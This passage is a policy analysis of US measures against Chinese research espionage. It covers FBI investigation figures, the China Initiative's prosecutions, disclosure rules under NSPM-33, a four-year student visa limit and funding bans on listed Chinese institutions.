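Supporters of tighter rules argue that the threat is much larger than the court record suggests. In January 2022 FBI director Christopher Wray said that more than 2,000 investigations concerned Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology. The bureau was opening a new case about every 12 hours, according to figures quoted by the House Homeland Security Committee (2025). That rate equals about 730 cases a year, while the China Initiative produced 77 known cases in three years. Few investigations therefore lead to charges, but these figures don't establish how many uncovered a real theft. Most of the investigations probably had nothing to do with universities.

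Ellis (2022), in *DOJ Emboldens China by Ending Initiative*, argues that the programme had many successes and that ending it early encouraged more espionage. The convictions in corporate cases support the claim of success, but they do not show that charging professors over disclosure helped. Thorp (2022), the editor of the *Science* journals, found "very little, if any evidence" that trade secrets had reached China early, in *The China Initiative must end*. This is a fair criticism of the prosecutions but weaker evidence about transfer itself, which disclosure cases seldom examine.

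Disclosure rules are still useful, because an agency cannot weigh the risks of a Chinese post it does not know about. NSPM-33 lets agencies respond to most failures to disclose by refusing or ending grants, which harms a careless scientist much less than an indictment. But the NIH inquiries were mostly administrative too, and Jia and colleagues found losses at universities with and without a publicly known investigation. Avoiding criminal charges is therefore not enough to keep scientists from dropping harmless work.

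The four-year visa limit is a poor tool for stopping technology transfer because it applies equally to a Chinese missile engineer and a Brazilian historian. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said the old system had "compromised national security", according to Xinhua's *Trump administration to limit international students' stay to 4 years* (2026). A regular review might catch a student who has switched to a sensitive subject, but it will also add work and uncertainty for students who pose no risk. Chinese students were already turning to other countries.

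The funding bans are better targeted, since they apply only to listed institutions. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wants every federal agency to adopt them. The bans are easy to follow because a university can check a partner's name against a list without judging the science. But a ban on a whole university also ends work with its civilian laboratories. Listing individual laboratories would preserve more harmless research, but American officials would have to keep track of thousands of them, and a Chinese university could move a project from a listed laboratory to an unlisted one.
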